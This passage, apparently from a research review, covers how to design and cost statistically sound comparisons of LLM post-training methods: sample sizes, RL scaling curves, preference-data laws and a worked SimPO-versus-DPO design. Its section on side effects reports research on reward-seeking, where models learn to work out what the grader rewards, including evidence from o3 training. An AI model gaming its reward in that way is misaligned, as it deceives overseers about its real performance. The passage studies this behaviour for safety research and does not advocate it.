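| 62% and 64% | 9,100 | 4,600 |

These figures hold only for a perfect judge. If the judge is right 70% of the time, the observed gap shrinks, and the number of separate prompts needed rises from 2,250 to about 15,000.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces noise in the score. In an example of Miller's where difficulty varies evenly across prompts, four answers per prompt halve the variance of the score, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and, in one of the paper's examples, triples the part of the variance that extra answers can't remove.

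Prompts that come in groups provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. On DROP, a reading test with about sixteen questions per passage, Miller's corrected standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. Understated standard errors seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

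Testing on more prompts measures two particular trained models more precisely, but it doesn't show whether the methods would rank the same way after retraining. If both methods vary between training runs as much as DPO did in Li's comparison of losses (a standard deviation of 2.3 points), detecting a true gap of 4 points takes about seven runs of each. Most studies in this field used between one and five.

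### Fitting a curve instead of comparing two scores

Even a precise comparison describes only the amount of training at which someone made it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured each method repeatedly during training and fitted a curve to the results:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the score after an amount of computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the score at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the score the method would approach with unlimited computing. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing at which the method has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ together describe the method's efficiency. More computing can make up for poor efficiency, but it cannot raise the ceiling.

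For example, suppose two methods both start at 20% and have $B = 1$. Method P has a ceiling of 50% and makes half of its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours, while method Q has a ceiling of 65% and needs 5,000 to make half of its gain.

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 35.0% | 44.0% | 46.3% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Method Q | 27.5% | 40.0% | 46.3% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

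A researcher who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours and compared final scores would choose P, which scores 13 points lower than Q at 100,000. The earlier measurements suggested that Q might overtake P, because between 1,000 and 4,000 hours Q gained 12.5 points and P only 9.

Khatri and colleagues found cases in which the setting that did better early in training did worse later. Training with small batches worked better at first and then fell behind. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the maximum performance.

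The experiments used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model, and a program checked the answers. Every 100 training steps, the team measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems, with sixteen attempts at each. The team first changed one design choice at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO. Computing the model's final layer at higher (32-bit) precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing the baseline's loss with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially.

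They then combined the best choices into the ScaleRL recipe and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per test. This time, hardly any single choice affected the ceiling. Going back to the old loss left the ceiling about the same and lowered the efficiency exponent $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. The 32-bit fix made little difference on the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped on a larger one. So the value of an improvement depended on what else was in the recipe. Papers that add a new loss to a plain baseline are measuring the improvement where it is likely to look largest.

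### How far the curves can be trusted

The team fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of their 16,000-hour runs, and the curves closely predicted the later scores. For their longest run, they fitted the first 50,000 GPU-hours and trained to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so the team treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

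But these forecasts reach only two to three times beyond the data, and a score that is levelling off is easy to extrapolate. The forecast also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A power law, the usual choice for predicting pre-training results, gave a ceiling of 1.0 for the longest run when fitted to the same range, and 0.74 when the fit left out more of the early measurements. Nor can a fitted curve predict a collapse. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and only stable recipes followed their predicted curves closely.

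A small laboratory may not be able to train far enough along the curve to fit it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), most reinforcement-learning runs covered only the early part, where the score is still rising, so the team estimated a local slope rather than a ceiling. A slope can show that one method is catching up with another, as Q did with P, but not where either will level off.

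The curves also describe performance on new problems of the kind used in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training mixtures and test subjects than for others. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against assuming that every reinforcement-learning environment has a scaling law. In Craftax, a simulated survival game, no single law described the best use of computing throughout training, although the fitted formulas were accurate over the range they covered.

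Nobody has yet shown that Khatri and colleagues' method works for human preferences, since all their rewards came from checking answers to mathematics and programming problems. It may fail for them because the formula only allows scores to rise towards a ceiling, whereas the quality of a model trained against a learned reward often rises and then falls as the model over-optimises that reward. A version for preferences would need a curve with a peak, such as the one Gao and colleagues fitted. Each of Khatri and colleagues' curves also holds for only one model and one dataset, so a curve for an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't predict the scores of a larger one.

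### Predicting what more preference data will buy

Aouad and colleagues did study preferences, though simulated ones. Their $\sqrt{\log M}$ law for the gain from $M$ comparisons lets a researcher forecast the value of a larger dataset from small ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pilot with 600 comparisons gives a gain of 0.50 and one with 6,000 gives 0.70. These are the forecasts for 300,000 comparisons under different assumptions about growth:

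| Gain grows with | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at 300,000 comparisons | 0.99 | 1.04 | 2.48 |

The two logarithmic forms give nearly the same predictions, so it hardly matters that the experiments couldn't always distinguish them. Growth with $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse in every setting, and a laboratory that assumed it would overestimate what its labelling budget could achieve by a factor of two and a half.

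The theory also implies that the KL divergence the data can support grows with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. A researcher who scales up the data and the training in equal proportion will over-optimise. It is therefore safer to measure two methods at several KL divergences each and compare their peaks than to stop both after the same number of steps.

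The law does not directly show which method is better. Its upper limit applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, by any method, which suggests that methods using the same fixed dataset differ in how close they get to a common limit. The proof assumes that the pairs were chosen in advance, without knowledge of the rewards, so it does not cover online methods that collect new labels during training.

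The evidence is narrower than the theory. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts and kept 300 comparisons per prompt, so they didn't test what happens when a laboratory collects more comparisons on the same prompts. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fit became slightly worse. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Predicting side effects

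A forecast of the score doesn't reveal what else a model will learn on the way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is

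$$q\,(1-q)\,g$$

where $q$ is the share of answers with the trait and $g$ is how much more reward they earn on average. The reward need not depend on the trait at all. In the paper's toy model, only a hidden quality earned reward, but a trait that tended to accompany that quality still became more common, and one that tended to accompany its absence became rarer.

A short experiment can easily miss the spread of a rare trait. With the same reward advantage, a trait present in half of the answers changes in frequency about 25 times as fast as one present in 1% of them, so a rare bad habit may barely increase in a small run but spread quickly in a longer one. An experimenter can get an earlier warning by measuring the trait's frequency, $q$, and its reward advantage, $g$, at the start instead of waiting for the behaviour to become common. These measurements would miss behaviour that first appears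 later, because a trait that no answer shows at the start can't spread this way.

The variety of the training tasks matters too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as working out what the grader rewards. A trick that works on only one task gets all the reinforcement if training covers just that task, but about a hundredth of it if training covers a hundred tasks, while a general strategy can earn reward on all of them. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very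 unlikely and still dominate if training was varied enough.

If this is right, a test on one or two tasks is badly suited to detecting reward-seeking, however many prompts it uses. The evidence from trained models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during the training of OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two models' training differed in many ways, so the conflicting results neither confirm nor refute the prediction about variety, but they do mean that a safety result from one family of models needs checking in another. All this work concerns reinforcement learning, and offline methods such as DPO may behave differently.

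### A worked design

SimPO and DPO make a good test case because Li's results left open whether model size caused SimPO's rise from last place to first. A better experiment could train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, use the results to predict the gap between the two methods at 14 billion, and then train models of that size to check the prediction.

| Part of the design | Explanation that it could rule out |
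|---|---|
| Three sizes from one family, with full training at each | The ranking changed because the model family or training procedure changed |
| Nine settings per method at each size and on each task | One method had settings that suited it better |
| Seven runs of the best setting | One lucky or faulty run decided the result |
| Two unlike tasks: TL;DR and multi-turn conversation | The lead exists only on short answers |
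| 2,250 prompts, shared by both methods | The gap is sampling error |
| Two judges from different families, and human labels for both methods | A judge favours one method's length or style |
| Harmful and harmless requests, before and after training | The winner gained by becoming less safe |
| A written prediction before the largest run | The researchers found an explanation after seeing the answer |

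To save compute, the team could train all nine settings for 30% of the full run, finish training only the best three, and repeat the winner with six more random seeds. This plan relies on Mahadik and colleagues' finding that partial runs predict final rankings fairly well, though less reliably at 14 billion parameters.

The number of human labels would limit the precision. If people and a judge disagree on 20% of comparisons, 500 labels per method measure the judge's average error to within about 4 points. This is enough to detect a judge that favours one method by 10 points, but not by 2.

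Two checks from *A Calibrated Instrument* take little effort. The first is a null test, in which researchers run the whole analysis on two groups of models trained by the same method. If the analysis finds a difference, it is too prone to false positives. If runs with different seeds give exactly the same score, something is wrong with the seeds, as happened in Li's first experiments. The second check is to state in advance how small a gap would count as no practical difference, perhaps 2 points. Otherwise, a result that isn't statistically significant can be mistaken for evidence that the methods are equal.

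Suppose SimPO trails DPO by 3 points at 1.7 billion parameters, ties it at 4 billion, and leads by 2 points at 8 billion. A straight line fitted to these gaps against the logarithm of model size predicts a lead of about 4 points at 14 billion. With seven runs and 2,250 shared prompts, each gap has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the 95% interval for the result at 14 billion is about -1 to +9 points.

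That is a wide range, even after a much more careful experiment than most published ones. A DPO lead of 3 points at 14 billion parameters would contradict the trend, but a tie or a SimPO lead of 8 points would not. The prediction would still be worth recording, because the researchers could no longer treat every outcome as support for their theory. If the two tasks gave opposite trends, the researchers could record a separate prediction for each, but they would have no basis for claiming that one method is better in general.

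### Whether small laboratories can afford it

The obvious objection to this design is its cost. It needs 240 training runs, including those stopped early. If GPU-hours rise linearly with model size between the DPO figures implied by Mahadik and colleagues' accounts, the three smaller models would take about 8,400 GPU-hours and the largest about 7,100. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $31,000 before paying for judges and human labels, and an online method would cost more.

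This is beyond many university groups but small by the field's standards. Khatri and colleagues' study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model with reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is about 7 million GPU-hours, 70 times Khatri and colleagues' longest run. Their extrapolations reached only two or three times beyond the data, far short of such a run.

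The objection applies most to the largest model and the number of model sizes, and less to the rest of the design. Sharing prompts between methods, running a null test and writing down a prediction add almost no expense. A group can offset the expense of more seeds and prompts by comparing far fewer methods than Spangher and colleagues did.

A group that can't afford the 14-billion-parameter run could publish its prediction and leave the test to a company that trains models of that size anyway. This depends on companies reporting such results, including those for methods they rejected, and they seldom do. Without those results, the group can still drop the largest model and limit its claim to the sizes it tested.
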